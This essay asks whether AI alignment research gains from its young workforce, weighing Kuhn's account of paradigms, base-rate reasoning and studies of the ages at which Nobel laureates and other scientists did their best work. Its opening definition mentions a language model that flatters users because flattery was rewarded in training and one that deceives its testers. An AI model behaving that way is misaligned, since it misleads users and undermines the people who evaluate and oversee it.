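# Age and scientific discovery: does a young workforce help AI alignment research?

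## What is the argument that youth helps alignment research?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. Failures range from small ones, such as a language model that flatters its users because flattery earned high ratings in training, to larger ones, such as a model that deceives the people testing it. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the modern subject grew out of the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, and most academics dismissed it as fringe until quite recently. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) describes three concepts of alignment, each with its own research programme, and argues that a measure that promotes one can work against another. Writers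 on the field's workforce often say "AI safety" instead, a wider term that usually includes security and policy work.

Most alignment researchers are young, and one common defence of this appeals to the history of science. Einstein was 26 when he published special relativity, and Werner Heisenberg was 23 when he found the first version of quantum mechanics. Old professors supposedly resist new ideas until they die, a claim historians call Planck's principle, after the physicist Max Planck. On this view, having many researchers in their twenties is not a weakness for the field.

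The defence rests on a belief much older than alignment research, that great innovations come from the young. The economist Benjamin Jones notes how widely people hold this belief in his introduction to a study of the ages of great inventors. He quotes a verse in which Paul Dirac, another founder of quantum mechanics, wrote that a physicist past thirty is better dead.

### The argument and its opposite

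People usually make the argument in passing. Written out as premises, it runs:

1. Young scientists make a disproportionate share of major discoveries.
2. They do so because they have no commitment to old ideas.
3. This advantage is greatest where no paradigm exists, that is, where researchers do not yet share theories and methods.
4. Alignment has no paradigm.
5. So alignment's young workforce is an asset.

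Researchers who have counted discoveries by age do not all agree that young scientists make more than their share. The review *Age and Scientific Genius* puts the typical peak of great scientific output in middle age.

Lack of commitment is only one of the explanations proposed for an advantage of youth. In *Middle-Aged Scientists are Most Potent*, the philosopher of science K. Brad Wray reports that people usually credit young scientists with challenging what their elders consider beyond question, accepting innovations sooner, and having more time and energy, because older colleagues are busy with administration and gate-keeping. The argument about alignment depends on the first two reasons, which concern ideas. If free time is what matters, a university could give a sixty-year-old the same advantage by removing their committee work, and a thirty-year-old who runs an organisation and supervises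 five people has already lost it.

The opposing argument also starts from alignment's lack of a paradigm. Without a textbook that sets out which problems matter and what counts as solving them, researchers have to rely on judgement. They develop that judgement mostly through years of doing research, preferably beside people who already have it, and alignment has few such people. On this view, the field mainly lacks experience, and its young workforce is a symptom of that shortage.

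Some evidence for this comes from interviews that MATS Research, which trains early-career researchers for the field, held with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They described many talented juniors arriving at organisations with too few senior people to supervise them, and each senior researcher can mentor only so many before quality drops. The skill they found hardest to cultivate was research taste, which is the ability to pick promising directions, scope a project sensibly and set priorities without constant guidance. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also reports a strong supply of young researchers and a shortage of senior ones to mentor them.

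These reports are good evidence about hiring but weaker evidence about discovery. An organisation short of supervisors will prefer people who need no supervision, even if others are more likely to have the next important idea. MATS Research also presents its report as a synthesis of impressions, not measurements. Transformer reports a more direct drawback of inexperience. Researchers in natural language processing (the older study of how computers handle text) complain that the recent influx of trainees in mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network) tends to reinvent existing methods. But the trouble may be less their age than that they have not read the older literature, and a fifty-year-old arriving from physics could make the same mistake.

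### Kuhn's paradigms

The word "paradigm" in this debate comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm is the body of theories, methods and model solutions that scientists in a mature science share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn*, it supplies them with puzzles and the tools for solving them. Students learn the paradigm by working through standard applications, and they accept the theory on the authority of teachers and textbooks. In research under a paradigm, which Kuhn calls normal science, failure to solve a puzzle discredits the scientist rather than the theory.

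Sticking with an established theory in this way often helps, even though it sounds dogmatic. Kuhn describes how, for sixty years after Newton's first computation, the predicted motion of the moon's perigee (the point of its orbit nearest the earth) was only half of what astronomers observed. A few people proposed changing the inverse square law of gravity, but nobody took them seriously. In 1750 the mathematician Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics used to apply the law, not in the law itself. The people committed to Newton's theory were right, and someone without that commitment could more easily have rejected the law by mistake.

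Sometimes, however, the anomaly persists. More and more of the field's leading scientists work on it, they try conflicting patches, and the rules of normal science become less clear. Kuhn calls this a crisis. He quotes the physicist Wolfgang Pauli, who wrote to a friend in the months before Heisenberg's paper that physics was terribly confused and that he wished he had been a movie comedian. A crisis can end with the old paradigm handling the problem after all, with scientists shelving it for a later generation, or with a revolution, in which a new paradigm replaces the old one.

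A preparadigmatic field has not yet had its first paradigm. *Maturing Scientific Communities*, a short summary of Kuhn's account, describes competing schools at this stage. Each school looks for the facts it thinks relevant, influenced by paradigms from other areas of thought, until one school wins. People often call alignment preparadigmatic. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a note by Dovetail, a research group working on the theory of agents, says the label means that the field has no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. It adds that researchers do broadly agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems that need a paradigm.

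### "Very young or very new"

Kuhn is also usually cited for the link between youth and new paradigms. He writes that the people who invent new paradigms have almost always been "either very young or very new to the field whose paradigm they change". He argues that they have little prior practice to commit them to the traditional rules, so they are especially likely to notice that the rules no longer work and to think of others.

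In a footnote, he says that the generalisation about youth is so common as to be a cliché and that almost any list of great theoretical contributions seems at a glance to support it, but that it "badly needs systematic investigation". The best data he knew of were in Harvey Lehman's *Age and Achievement* (1953), which did not separate contributions that rebuild a science's basic concepts from the rest.

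Kuhn's remark is about people who overthrew an existing paradigm. They had an advantage because they had not absorbed the rules that everyone around them had. A preparadigmatic field, one that has never had a paradigm, has no such rules, so a researcher of sixty has no more of them to unlearn than one of twenty-five. Taken strictly, Kuhn's reason therefore gives the young no advantage in such a field, which is where the argument needs their advantage to be greatest.

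A defender could reply that Kuhn himself says research in a crisis very much resembles research before the first paradigm, except that in a crisis the disagreement is smaller and better defined. If young scientists do well in a crisis, they may also do well in a field that has no paradigm yet. But the resemblance Kuhn describes is in how loose the rules are. It doesn't extend to what made youth useful in a crisis, which was the presence of many older scientists attached to a failing theory.

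The other reply, that older people bring commitments from their previous subject to a new one, is better. A veteran of machine learning might treat alignment as another problem of raising a test score, and an economist might see only incentives. This is plausible, and it fits the account of early schools borrowing from elsewhere. But a 24-year-old with a new machine learning degree also brings commitments, having learned the same habits more recently. Someone who enters alignment directly at 21 doesn't stay uncommitted for long either. Transformer describes a tight-knit community whose research gathers around a few clusters of ideas, and a newcomer can absorb that community's assumptions as thoroughly as physicists absorbed Newton's.

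Kuhn's phrase also covers people of any age who are new to a field, so a scientist of 55 who changed subjects last year fits it as well as a doctoral student does. Evidence that outsiders found new paradigms would support recruiting outsiders, and some of the best candidates might be in late middle age.

### Four meanings of "young"

Much of the argument's appeal comes from a word that shifts its meaning along the way. People use "young" in this debate for four different things, and a person or a subject can be young in one of these senses alone:

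- Few years lived. A mathematician of 26 who published a first paper on number theory at 15, and has worked on it ever since, is young in years but has a decade of research behind her in a very old subject.
- Few years of research. An engineer of 50 who has designed bridges for half her life and has just published her first paper, on bridges, is a beginner only as a researcher. Large studies usually measure this by career age, the number of years since a scientist's first publication.
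- Newness to a subject. A physicist of 60 with a long list of publications who took up botany last spring is a newcomer, and nothing else about him or botany is young.
- Newness of the subject itself. Suppose a branch of engineering is ten years old and everyone in it is past fifty and has been there from the start. The field is new and its workforce is not young.

The senses of "young" overlap in practice. Most doctoral students are young in the first three senses at once, and nobody can have more than three years' experience in a subject that is three years old, so it is easy to slip from one sense to another without noticing. When 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety technical research* says that "the field really is very young", it means that new research directions keep appearing. *An Outsider's Roadmap into AI Safety Research* (2025) describes the field as young enough for newcomers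 with the right skills to contribute. Both statements are about the field, so they are as encouraging to a 55-year-old as to a graduate student.

The premises use "young" in different senses. Statistics on discovery measure age or years since a first paper. The point about freedom from old ideas best fits newcomers to a field, whatever their age. The lack of a paradigm is a feature of a young subject. The conclusion is about a workforce that is both young and new to research. The argument therefore needs evidence that an advantage found for one kind of youth carries over to the others.

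### The base rate

Even the plain claim that young scientists make a disproportionate share of discoveries needs a figure that lists of youthful geniuses leave out. Disproportionate to what? If 60% of scientists are under 40 and they make 60% of the discoveries, youth confers no advantage at all. The share of working scientists who belong to an age group is its base rate, and the measure of advantage is

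advantage = share of discoveries ÷ share of scientists.

A value of 1 means that the group's share of discoveries equals its share of the workforce. In every row below, people under 40 make 60% of discoveries, and only their share of the workforce changes.

| Scientists under 40 | Discoveries by under-40s | Advantage | Discoveries per head, against older scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 2.25 times as many |
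| 60% | 60% | 1.0 | the same |
| 75% | 60% | 0.8 | half as many |

Most discoveries in a science can come from people under 40 whether its young scientists are more than twice as productive as their elders or half as productive.

A fast-growing science will always seem to be a young person's field, because growth raises the share of its scientists who are young. Suppose that careers run from 25 to 65, nobody leaves early, and each decade's intake is double the one before. Then 8 of every 15 scientists are under 35, and they will make just over half of all discoveries even if age makes no difference.

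Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, found that before 1905, 60% of Nobel laureates in physics had done their winning work before they were 40, as had 63% in medicine and 69% in chemistry. By 2000 the figure for physics was 19%. These percentages alone don't show whether youth was an advantage in 1900 or in 2000, because that also depends on what share of all physicists were under 40 at each date.

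Kuhn's remark has the same problem, and the "or" makes it worse. If 40% of a field's researchers count as young and a third of the rest are new to it, then 60% of the field is either young or new. That group could produce 60% of the new paradigms without being any better at it than everyone else. "Almost always" means more than 60%, so youth or newness may well help, but the excess over the base rate is smaller than the phrase suggests. His list also leaves out the young people and newcomers who proposed a new paradigm and were wrong, like those who wanted to amend Newton's law to fit the moon's motion.

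Finally, even if a careful count did give the young an advantage of 1.5, it would not show that a field gains by having hardly any older scientists. The count would come from sciences in which the young worked among older colleagues who taught them, chose some of their problems and told them when they were repeating earlier work.

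## At what age do scientists do their best work?

The psychologist Harvey Lehman compiled the best figures that Kuhn knew of. For *Age and Achievement* (1953), he listed the contributions that historians of each science considered important, worked out how old each scientist was when the contribution was first published, and counted the contributions in each age range, typically five years wide. In every discipline, scientists under 40 had produced the most. The peak came in the late twenties for chemistry, the early thirties for physics and mathematics, and the late thirties for geology and astronomy. *Age and Scholarly Impact* (Over, 1989) reports that the choice of history book made little difference to the curve. The quantity of work held up for longer. Time magazine, covering one of Lehman's articles, reported that talented men kept up their output fairly well until about 50.

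Some critics suspected that early deaths had distorted the counts, because a chemist who dies at 38 can add only to the totals for younger ages. In response, Lehman redrew the curve using only scientists who had lived past 70, and its shape barely changed.

In 1958 the psychologist Wayne Dennis raised a harder problem: Lehman's counts didn't adjust for the number of scientists of each age, and rapid growth had filled science with young people. Growth also makes it harder for scientists to stand out later in life, because they have more competitors. American universities awarded 545 doctorates in psychology in 1930–34 and 11,939 in 1970–74. A psychologist who graduated in 1932 competed for notice with a few hundred people of her own generation, and forty years later with a group of new graduates 22 times as large. Even if her work was just as good at 67, it could be much less likely to earn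 her a place in a history of the subject. *Age and outstanding achievement* (Simonton, 1988) lists this "differential competition" among the main methodological problems in a century of such research.

The advantage of youth can disappear after adjusting for the number of scientists at each age. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman compared the ages at which American Nobel laureates did their winning work with the ages of American scientists in general. Most of the laureates had been young when they did that work, but most scientists were young too, and the two age distributions were similar.

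Over ran a different check, pairing psychologists' highly cited articles with little-cited ones that came from the same journals and had the same number of authors. In the larger of his two samples, which had 539 pairs, first authors less than ten years past their doctorate wrote about 58% of the highly cited articles and about 66% of the little-cited ones. But this is only evidence about the odds for each article. Older psychologists publish less, so they may produce fewer influential articles per head even if each article is just as likely to be influential.

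### Nobel laureates

The Nobel prizes provide a list of great achievements that doesn't depend on one historian's choices. In *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, Jones and Weinberg studied all 525 laureates who won science prizes up to 2008: 182 in physics, 153 in chemistry and 190 in medicine. Because the award can come decades after the discovery, they searched biographies and the scientific literature for the year in which each laureate did the winning work. When that work took several years, they sometimes used the middle year.

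The table gives the mean age at which laureates did that work, with the rise from the early period to the late one.

| Field | Whole period | Work done by 1905 | Work done from 1985 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 37.2 | 36.9 | 50.3 | 13.4 years |
| Chemistry | 40.2 | 36.1 | 46.3 | 10.2 years |
| Medicine | 39.9 | 37.6 | 45.0 | 7.4 years |

Over the whole period, the largest gap between two fields' average ages was only three years, between physics and chemistry. Even the smallest rise within a field over time was more than twice that. Physics has the lowest average age for the whole period but the highest for work done since 1985, so the order of the fields changes over time too. The age at which physicists peak therefore depends on the period, and Lehman's ranking of the sciences by peak age reflects particular decades more than lasting differences between fields.

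Very early success became rare in physics, chemistry and medicine. Before 1905, people under 30 did about a fifth of the prize-winning work, but by the end of the century they did almost none. In chemistry, the share of winning work done before 40 fell from 66% in 1900 to nearly zero in 2000, an even steeper fall than in physics. Prize-winning physicists first got younger, during the years of quantum mechanics, and then older. In medicine, the share done before 40 showed no substantial trend. The end-of-century figures are read from smoothed curves, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact percentages.

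Even so, a scientist's field and era are poor predictors of their age when they did their prize-winning work. Differences between fields account for 2.48% of the variation in that age, and changes over time within fields account for 12.33%. The rest, more than 85%, is variation among great scientists working in the same field and decade.

Could the laureates have got older simply because scientists in general did? Some parts of the workforce certainly aged. Young scientists led 18% of the main research grants from the US National Institutes of Health in 1983 and about 3% in 2010, according to Clancy, in *Age and the Impact of Innovations*. Jones had taken up this problem in *Age and Great Invention* (2010), which covers great inventors as well as Nobel laureates. The age at which they produced their notable innovations rose by about six years over the twentieth century. To find out why, he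 treated the number of innovations at each age as a product:

innovations at age *a* = people of age *a* × innovations per person of that age.

The average age at which people produce major ideas can rise because the population is older or because what people achieve at a given age has changed. Since the population's age structure is known, a statistical model can estimate the second effect separately. Jones found that this effect was large. Innovators at the end of the twentieth century began producing major ideas about eight years later in life than those at its start, and they didn't make up for the delay by being more productive after early middle age. Jones and Weinberg likewise found that demographic change did not explain the decline of early success among Nobel laureates. They connect that decline with longer training and a falling share of theoretical work.

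### Dating a discovery

A laureate's age at discovery also depends on whether one uses the start or the end of the research, so the same data can be used to argue for youth or for experience. Stephan and Levin (1993), in *Age and the Nobel Prize Revisited*, recorded both dates for the research behind 414 prizes. The average laureate was 32.7 at the start and 42.6 at the end, with a midpoint of 37.6. In chemistry the work took about twelve years, from age 31.6 to 43.8.

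For the argument about fresh minds, the starting age is probably the better measure, since that is when a scientist chooses the problem and how to approach it. About 71% of these laureates had begun their winning work by 35, and only 13 of the 414 began it after 50. Stephan and Levin conclude that the odds of starting such work fall dramatically after 40. But they did not divide the number of laureates by the number of scientists at each age, so Dennis's objection applies to the size of that fall. It probably can't explain all of the fall, because the number of working scientists does not drop nearly as sharply between 35 and 50.

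Newer counts find that laureates were older when they did their prize-winning work. In *The age at which Nobel Prize research is conducted*, Bjørk (2019) averaged each laureate's age over all of their papers cited in the Nobel Foundation's scientific background document for the prize, rather than choosing one key paper. Laureates had an average of 9.6 such papers. The mean ages were 42.0 in physics (prizes from 1995), 46.5 in chemistry (from 2000) and 45.1 in medicine (from 2006). *A dataset of publication records for Nobel laureates*, which also covers earlier prizes and uses only one or two papers for most laureates, gives 37.9, 41.0 and 41.6. Some of the gap reflects the later period, and some probably comes from the method, because an average over nine papers includes follow-up work.

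Bjørk's 42.0 for physics is lower than the 50.3 in the table, but the two figures cover different groups of winners. Bjørk included everyone who won since 1995, many of them for work from decades earlier, while Jones and Weinberg included everyone who did their winning work since 1985. When Bjørk compared the two sets of data over the same years, the age distributions did not differ significantly in any of the three fields.

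The Nobel prizes of the 2020s have gone to work done at very different ages. Syukuro Manabe shared the 2021 physics prize for modelling the atmosphere in the 1960s, when he was in his thirties. Katalin Karikó was 50 when she and Drew Weissman published the 2005 paper that led to mRNA vaccines and to the 2023 medicine prize. John Jumper was 35 and Demis Hassabis 44 when AlphaFold 2, their system for predicting the shapes of proteins, achieved the results that earned them a share of the 2024 chemistry prize. These few examples can't establish an average age, but they show that scientists still win prizes for work done in their thirties and around 50.

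### What prize data leave out

Manabe's half-century wait was unusual, but long waits are normal. Scientific American's *Hidden Patterns Show Nobel Prize Science Trends* gives an average of 20 years between the earliest work that a prize honours and the award. The wait grew from about 10 years in the 1920s to about 25 in the 2000s, according to studies summarised in *From North American hegemony to global competition for scientific leadership?*. *The Nobel Prize delay* (2014) extended the trend and projected that by the end of this century the average laureate would receive the prize at the average age of death.

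The age at which scientists win a prize can be a very misleading guide to the age at which they did the work. Akst's *When Nobel Laureates Earn Their Awards* reports an analysis of the Nobel Prize in medicine in which the winners of 1983–2015 were 7.6 years older when they won than those of 1950–1982, although both groups had done their research at about the same age.

The wait also affects who gets onto the list, because the committees do not honour people who have died. With a wait of 25 years, someone who makes a discovery at 30 has to live to 55, while someone who makes one at 60 has to live to 85. The list therefore favours people who made their discoveries young. This bias should have grown as the wait lengthened, yet the average age at discovery still rose, so the bias can't explain the rise.

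The most recent figures are distorted in the opposite direction. Jones and Weinberg's data end in 2008, so work from 1990 could be included only if it won a prize within 18 years. Later prizes for work from that period will go mostly to people who were young enough when they did it to live until the award, so the late-period average of 50.3 for physics will probably fall. That average is also imprecise, with a standard error of 3.2 years. Laureates did get older over the century, but the table may exaggerate the increase.

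The committees also divide each prize among at most three people. When a large team makes a discovery, the head of the laboratory may get the credit instead of the doctoral student who first saw the odd result, which makes discoverers look older than they were.

The largest omission from prize data is the scientists who tried and failed. Suppose that 1,000 scientists aged 27 and 1,000 aged 47 each spend five years on a bold idea, and that four of the younger group and two of the older group eventually win a prize. The younger scientists were twice as likely to win, but a field of 500 researchers could expect only two winners if all of them were 27 and one if all of them were 47. Most of what the field achieved would depend on the other 498 or 499. Prize data don't show how useful those people's work was, or how many of them spent five years on a mistake that an experienced colleague would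 have spotted.

### Ordinary scientists

Age makes less difference among scientists who don't win prizes. The sociologist Stephen Cole sampled chemists, geologists, physicists, psychologists and sociologists at American universities and studied what they published between 1965 and 1969. Their output peaked in their late thirties or forties. Quality, which Cole measured by citations, was about the same at every age from 30 to 50 and slightly lower after that.

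*Age and Achievement in Mathematics* (Stern, 1978) applied Cole's method to 435 mathematicians, because people claim an advantage for the young more confidently in mathematics than in almost any other field. Over five years, mathematicians under 35 published an average of 5.12 papers each, compared with 7.33 for those aged 35 to 39, 3.49 for those in their late forties, and 6.11 for those 60 and over. Stern saw no overall relationship between age and output. She also warned that such studies may overstate the productivity of older scientists, since those who get little recognition early on tend to leave academia and drop out of the sample.

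*The Effects of Aging on Researchers' Publication and Citation Patterns* (Gingras, Larivière and colleagues, 2008) is a much larger study, covering 6,388 professors in Quebec who published at least one paper between 2000 and 2007. The number of papers per year rose steeply from age 28 to 40 and more slowly until 50, then stayed level among professors who were still publishing.

The average number of citations per paper, adjusted for field, fell from age 28 to about 50 and then rose until 70. But the number of papers that each active professor placed among the most cited 10% rose all the way to 70. The average could fall while this number rose because older professors write more papers of every kind. For example, a professor of 30 might publish five papers, one of them highly cited, while a professor of 50 publishes twenty, three of them highly cited. The younger professor has a larger share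 of highly cited papers, 20% against 15%, but the older one has three times as many.

Neither measure shows who had the ideas. Gingras and colleagues gave every co-author full credit for a paper. They also found that as professors age, they move towards the end of the author list and sign fewer papers as first author, the position that usually marks the main contributor. A 60-year-old professor with many highly cited papers may be running a good team of 30-year-olds. In that case, both age groups deserve credit, and the papers are evidence for mixing ages.

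Another finding is more favourable to professors under 40. Professors cited increasingly recent literature until the age of 40, and increasingly old literature from 41 onwards. Gingras and colleagues take this as a sign that older professors are further from the research front. But 28-year-old professors cited older work than 38-year-olds did, so by this measure professors needed about a decade of research to get closest to the front.

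The study compares people of different ages over the same eight years and doesn't follow anyone through a career. Quebec's younger professors had won their posts in a tougher job market than those hired in the 1960s and 1970s, so hiring rather than age may explain some of the differences.

In the Quebec data, 22% of professors were under 40. If physicists around 2000 had a similar age structure, those under 40 did slightly less than their share of prize-winning physics, because they produced 19% of it (19 ÷ 22 is about 0.86). The comparison is crude because the 22% covers every subject in one Canadian province. It also leaves out doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and counting them would make young scientists look even less productive.

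### The case for middle age

A 2003 study by Wray compared the number of discoveries with the number of scientists in each age group. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns*, an earlier version of the Quebec paper, reports that Wray found middle-aged scientists, not young ones, responsible for a disproportionate number of significant discoveries. If that is right, the first premise of the argument for alignment's young workforce is false as a general claim about science and would have to be limited to particular periods or kinds of work.

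Wray argues in *Los investigadores de mediana edad son más productivos* that scientists need more than a good idea to make a significant contribution. They also need colleagues who will help them advance it, and often expensive equipment, and middle-aged scientists are more likely to have both. This explanation has little to do with how the mind ages, so an organisation could give a 28-year-old much of the same advantage by providing a budget and introductions, although a network of colleagues who trust their judgement takes longer to build. Wray adds that a science still needs plenty of young people, because without them it will later run short of middle-aged scientists.

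## Why do some scientists peak early and others late?

Great scientists in the same field and decade do their best work at very different ages, so differences between fields can't fully explain why some peak early and others late. Researchers have offered four main explanations: how much a scientist must learn before starting, the kind of work they do, how fast they use up their ideas, and chance. Each implies something different about who will do well in a new field.

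### The burden of knowledge

Scientists have to learn much of what others have found before they can add to it, and every discovery gives the next generation more to learn. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, calls this the burden of knowledge. People can respond by training for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by learning a narrower area, which makes them depend on colleagues for everything outside it. Jones gives the microprocessor as an example of narrowness. Ted Hoff had the idea and worked on it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their design into a working chip, so they needed a specialist, Federico Faggin.

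Jones looked for both responses in the 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999. Patents don't list birth dates, so he found the ages of about 56,000 inventors by matching their names and postcodes with a public website of birthdays. The average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. The average team grew from 1.73 inventors to 2.33, and the chance that a lone inventor's next patent would be in a different technical field fell by about 6% per decade. The rise in age probably understates the delay, because Jones counted only people whose first patent came between 25 and 35, which excluded anyone whose longer training delayed it to 36 or later.

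Jones's comparison of fields gives little support to the idea that people make discoveries earlier in a new field because it has less literature to learn. He estimated the depth of knowledge behind a patent by counting the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Where knowledge was deeper, inventors worked in larger teams and changed field less often, but they were hardly any older at their first patent. The average age at first patent was about 29 in 31 of 36 technical categories, and an increase of one standard deviation in depth went with a rise of at most 0.1 years.

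Jones explains this by people's choice of career. If a shallow field offered the same rewards for less training, people would crowd into it until the rewards fell. In his model this goes on until people in every field find it worthwhile to train for the same time, and what varies is how much of the field they cover:

amount learned = breadth of expertise × depth of knowledge.

Someone with enough training to learn 100 units of knowledge can cover ten topics in a field where each takes 10 units, but only two where each takes 50. Because topics in a new field take less to learn, its researchers should be broad and work in small teams, but they need not be especially young. The young might still have an advantage in the first few years, before many others join the field. A new field can also require knowledge of older ones. For example, how much alignment researchers must learn depends partly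 on how much machine learning they need to know.

### Conceptual and experimental innovators

The economist David Galenson explains early and late peaks by the kind of work people do. Conceptual innovators, such as Einstein, start from a new abstract idea and deduce its consequences. Experimental innovators, such as Darwin, accumulate evidence by trial and error, not necessarily in a laboratory, and reach general conclusions gradually. Conceptual innovators have to imagine breaking a convention, which becomes harder as their habits of thought set. Experimental innovators benefit from every extra year of evidence.

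Weinberg and Galenson tested the distinction in *Creative Careers* (2019) on 31 winners of the Nobel prize in economics, born in 1926 or earlier, who published mainly in English. They found the years in which each laureate published exceptionally highly cited work, and examined up to 19 pages of the main work from each of those years. They counted equations, formal assumptions, proofs and mathematical appendices as signs of conceptual work, and references to specific places, periods, industries or commodities as signs of experimental work. They then used the laureates' rankings on these measures to build a scale that runs from Douglass North, an economic historian, to Harry Markowitz, who founded the mathematical theory of investment portfolios.

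The estimated chance of producing an important work peaked at age 28.8 for the most conceptual laureate and at 56.9 for the most experimental. For the single best work, the peaks were about 25 and the mid-fifties.

Those ages come from the two ends of a fitted curve, and the gap between them depends heavily on how one dates the best work. The table gives the average age at best work that Weinberg and Galenson's regressions predict for each end.

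| Method of dating the best work | Most conceptual | Most experimental | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with the most citations | 32.5 | 53.2 | 20.7 years |
| Jones's midpoints, from biographical sources | 29.1 | 42.0 | 12.9 years |
| Van Dalen's dates, from several kinds of source | 32.6 | 43.1 | 10.5 years |

Using citations to date a scientist's best work can place experimental work very late, because the most cited work may be a book that sums up decades of research. For example, Robert Fogel's most cited work is a book on American slavery that he published in 1989, in his early sixties. If we use biographical dates instead, the most experimental laureates did their best work in their early forties. That is much less striking, but they were still at least ten years older than the most conceptual laureates.

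People don't seem to change from one type to the other as they age. Lasting differences between laureates accounted for 71.6% of the variation on the scale, and age for 1.1%.

In a new field nobody has twenty years of observations to generalise from, so conceptual innovators should make most of the early advances. Weinberg and Galenson conclude that newness to a field is what helps conceptual innovators. But their data can't easily separate newness from age, because most economists enter the subject in their twenties and gain age and experience together.

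### Simonton's stock of ideas

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton treats a career as the gradual using-up of a stock of ideas. In his 1997 model, which Hambrick (1998) summarises, a scientist begins with *m* workable ideas that they could have in a lifetime. They think of these at a rate *a*, in proportion to the number still left, and turn the ideas in their notebooks into finished work at a rate *b*, in proportion to the number waiting there. Output is low at first because the notebooks are empty, and low at the end because few ideas remain. Solving the equations gives the output in career year *t*:

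p(t) = c(e^(−at) − e^(−bt)), where c = abm ÷ (b − a).

Output peaks when ideas enter the notebooks exactly as fast as they leave, which happens at

t = ln(b/a) ÷ (b − a).

With *a* = 0.04 and *b* = 0.05, the time from start to peak is 0.223 ÷ 0.01, or about 22 years. Someone who starts at 25 peaks at 47, and someone who starts at 35 peaks at 57. Doubling both rates, to 0.08 and 0.10, halves the time to about 11 years, so someone who starts at 25 peaks at 36. The stock *m* doesn't appear in the formula for the peak, so a scientist with more ideas produces more at every age but peaks no earlier.

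| Years into career | Output as a share of the peak, slow rates | Output as a share of the peak, fast rates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49% | 78% |
| 10 | 78% | 99% |
| 20 | 99% | 81% |
| 30 | 95% | 50% |
| 40 | 81% | 27% |

Simonton expects fast rates in fields whose concepts are simple, abstract or finite in number, and slow rates in fields with complex material. He therefore expects poets to decline sooner than historians. According to UC Davis' *Piqued About Your Creative Peak in Life?*, people in history and philosophy tend to peak late and decline less. Simonton also holds that the ratio of major works to all works stays about the same through a career. This equal-odds rule implies that the best work will usually come when output is highest.

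The model's prediction is discouraging for a field full of beginners. Three years into their careers, scientists with the slow rates are predicted to work at 32% of their peak output, and those with the fast rates at 56%. The prediction for an older newcomer is unclear. According to an article in Scientific American, career age matters more than years lived, so late starters peak later. But a physicist who takes up a new subject at 50 could be counted as 25 years into her career or as just starting, and the equation doesn't specify which. If the change gives her a fresh stock of ideas, her most productive years may still be ahead.

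A more basic weakness of the model is that an ordinary polynomial curve can fit the same data just as well. Simonton defends the model by arguing that its rates have a psychological meaning, unlike polynomial coefficients. But as Hambrick points out, the model doesn't tie the rates to particular mental processes, and nobody can measure a person's stock of ideas in advance.

### Chance

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, studied 2,887 physicists who had each published for at least 20 years. They identified each physicist's most cited paper, counting citations in the ten years after publication, and found that most of these papers came in the first 20 years of a career. When they randomly shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers, keeping the publication dates fixed, the shuffled careers peaked at the same time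 as the real ones. The early peak therefore reflected how many papers the physicists published in each period, not how good those papers were.

Sinatra and colleagues found that a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any other in order of publication. They call this the random-impact rule, and found the same pattern in six other disciplines, including biology, chemistry and economics. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel prize for his first published paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale forced him to retire.

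To see what the rule implies about age, take a scientist who writes 50 papers before turning 40 and 40 papers afterwards. The chance that her best paper comes before 40 is

50 ÷ (50 + 40) = 56%.

If she had written 30 papers before 40 and 60 afterwards, the chance would be 33%. Only the number of papers at each age has changed, and their quality is the same before and after 40.

The rule compares papers by the same scientist, so it doesn't imply that all scientists are equal. In Sinatra and colleagues' model, a paper's impact is the project's potential, which is luck, multiplied by *Q*, a measure of how well the scientist turns projects into cited papers. A scientist with a *Q* of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers to expect 30 citations for the most cited one. A scientist with a *Q* of 10 and the same number of papers can expect 250. *Q* hardly changes over a career. Among physicists with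 at least 50 papers, the values for the first and second halves of their careers differed by no more than chance would produce in 95% of cases.

If this holds in a new field, an organisation gains nothing from youth itself. It should look for people with a high *Q*, whose best papers may come at 30 or at 60. However, estimating *Q* takes perhaps 20 papers, and few people in their twenties have published that many.

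### Hot streaks

A scientist's best papers tend to come close together. Liu, Wang and colleagues found in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) that a scientist's two most cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as they would be by chance. They attribute this to hot streaks, periods when a person's work is consistently better than usual. Of the 20,040 scientists they studied, 90% had at least one hot streak, and most of those had only one. Streaks typically lasted about 3.7 years, and scientists published no more papers than usual during them.

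Hot streaks are compatible with the random-impact rule because they begin at random points in a scientist's sequence of papers. The best paper can therefore fall anywhere in the sequence, but the second best is probably close to it. *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science* (2024) confirmed this clustering, and *Scientific elite revisited* (2020) found it among Nobel laureates too.

Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, found that scientists tended to work on a wide range of topics before a hot streak and then to concentrate on a few. A streak was 19.2% more likely than the baseline to start when a period of exploring was followed by a period of focus, and less likely when either occurred without the other. This is a correlation, and people may stay with a topic because they have had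 success with it. But the pattern held after the researchers controlled for career stage, so it isn't limited to beginners.

### Evidence against the random-impact rule

American professors tend to write their most cited papers before they win tenure, a permanent post, which is earlier than the random-impact rule predicts. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, followed 12,611 professors from five years before tenure to five years after. Comparison groups of researchers outside the tenure system did follow the rule, so competition for a permanent job probably explains the early peak better than youth does. After tenure, the professors' papers combined earlier work in more unusual ways but were less often among the most cited 5%, which suggests that some of them used their job security to take risks.

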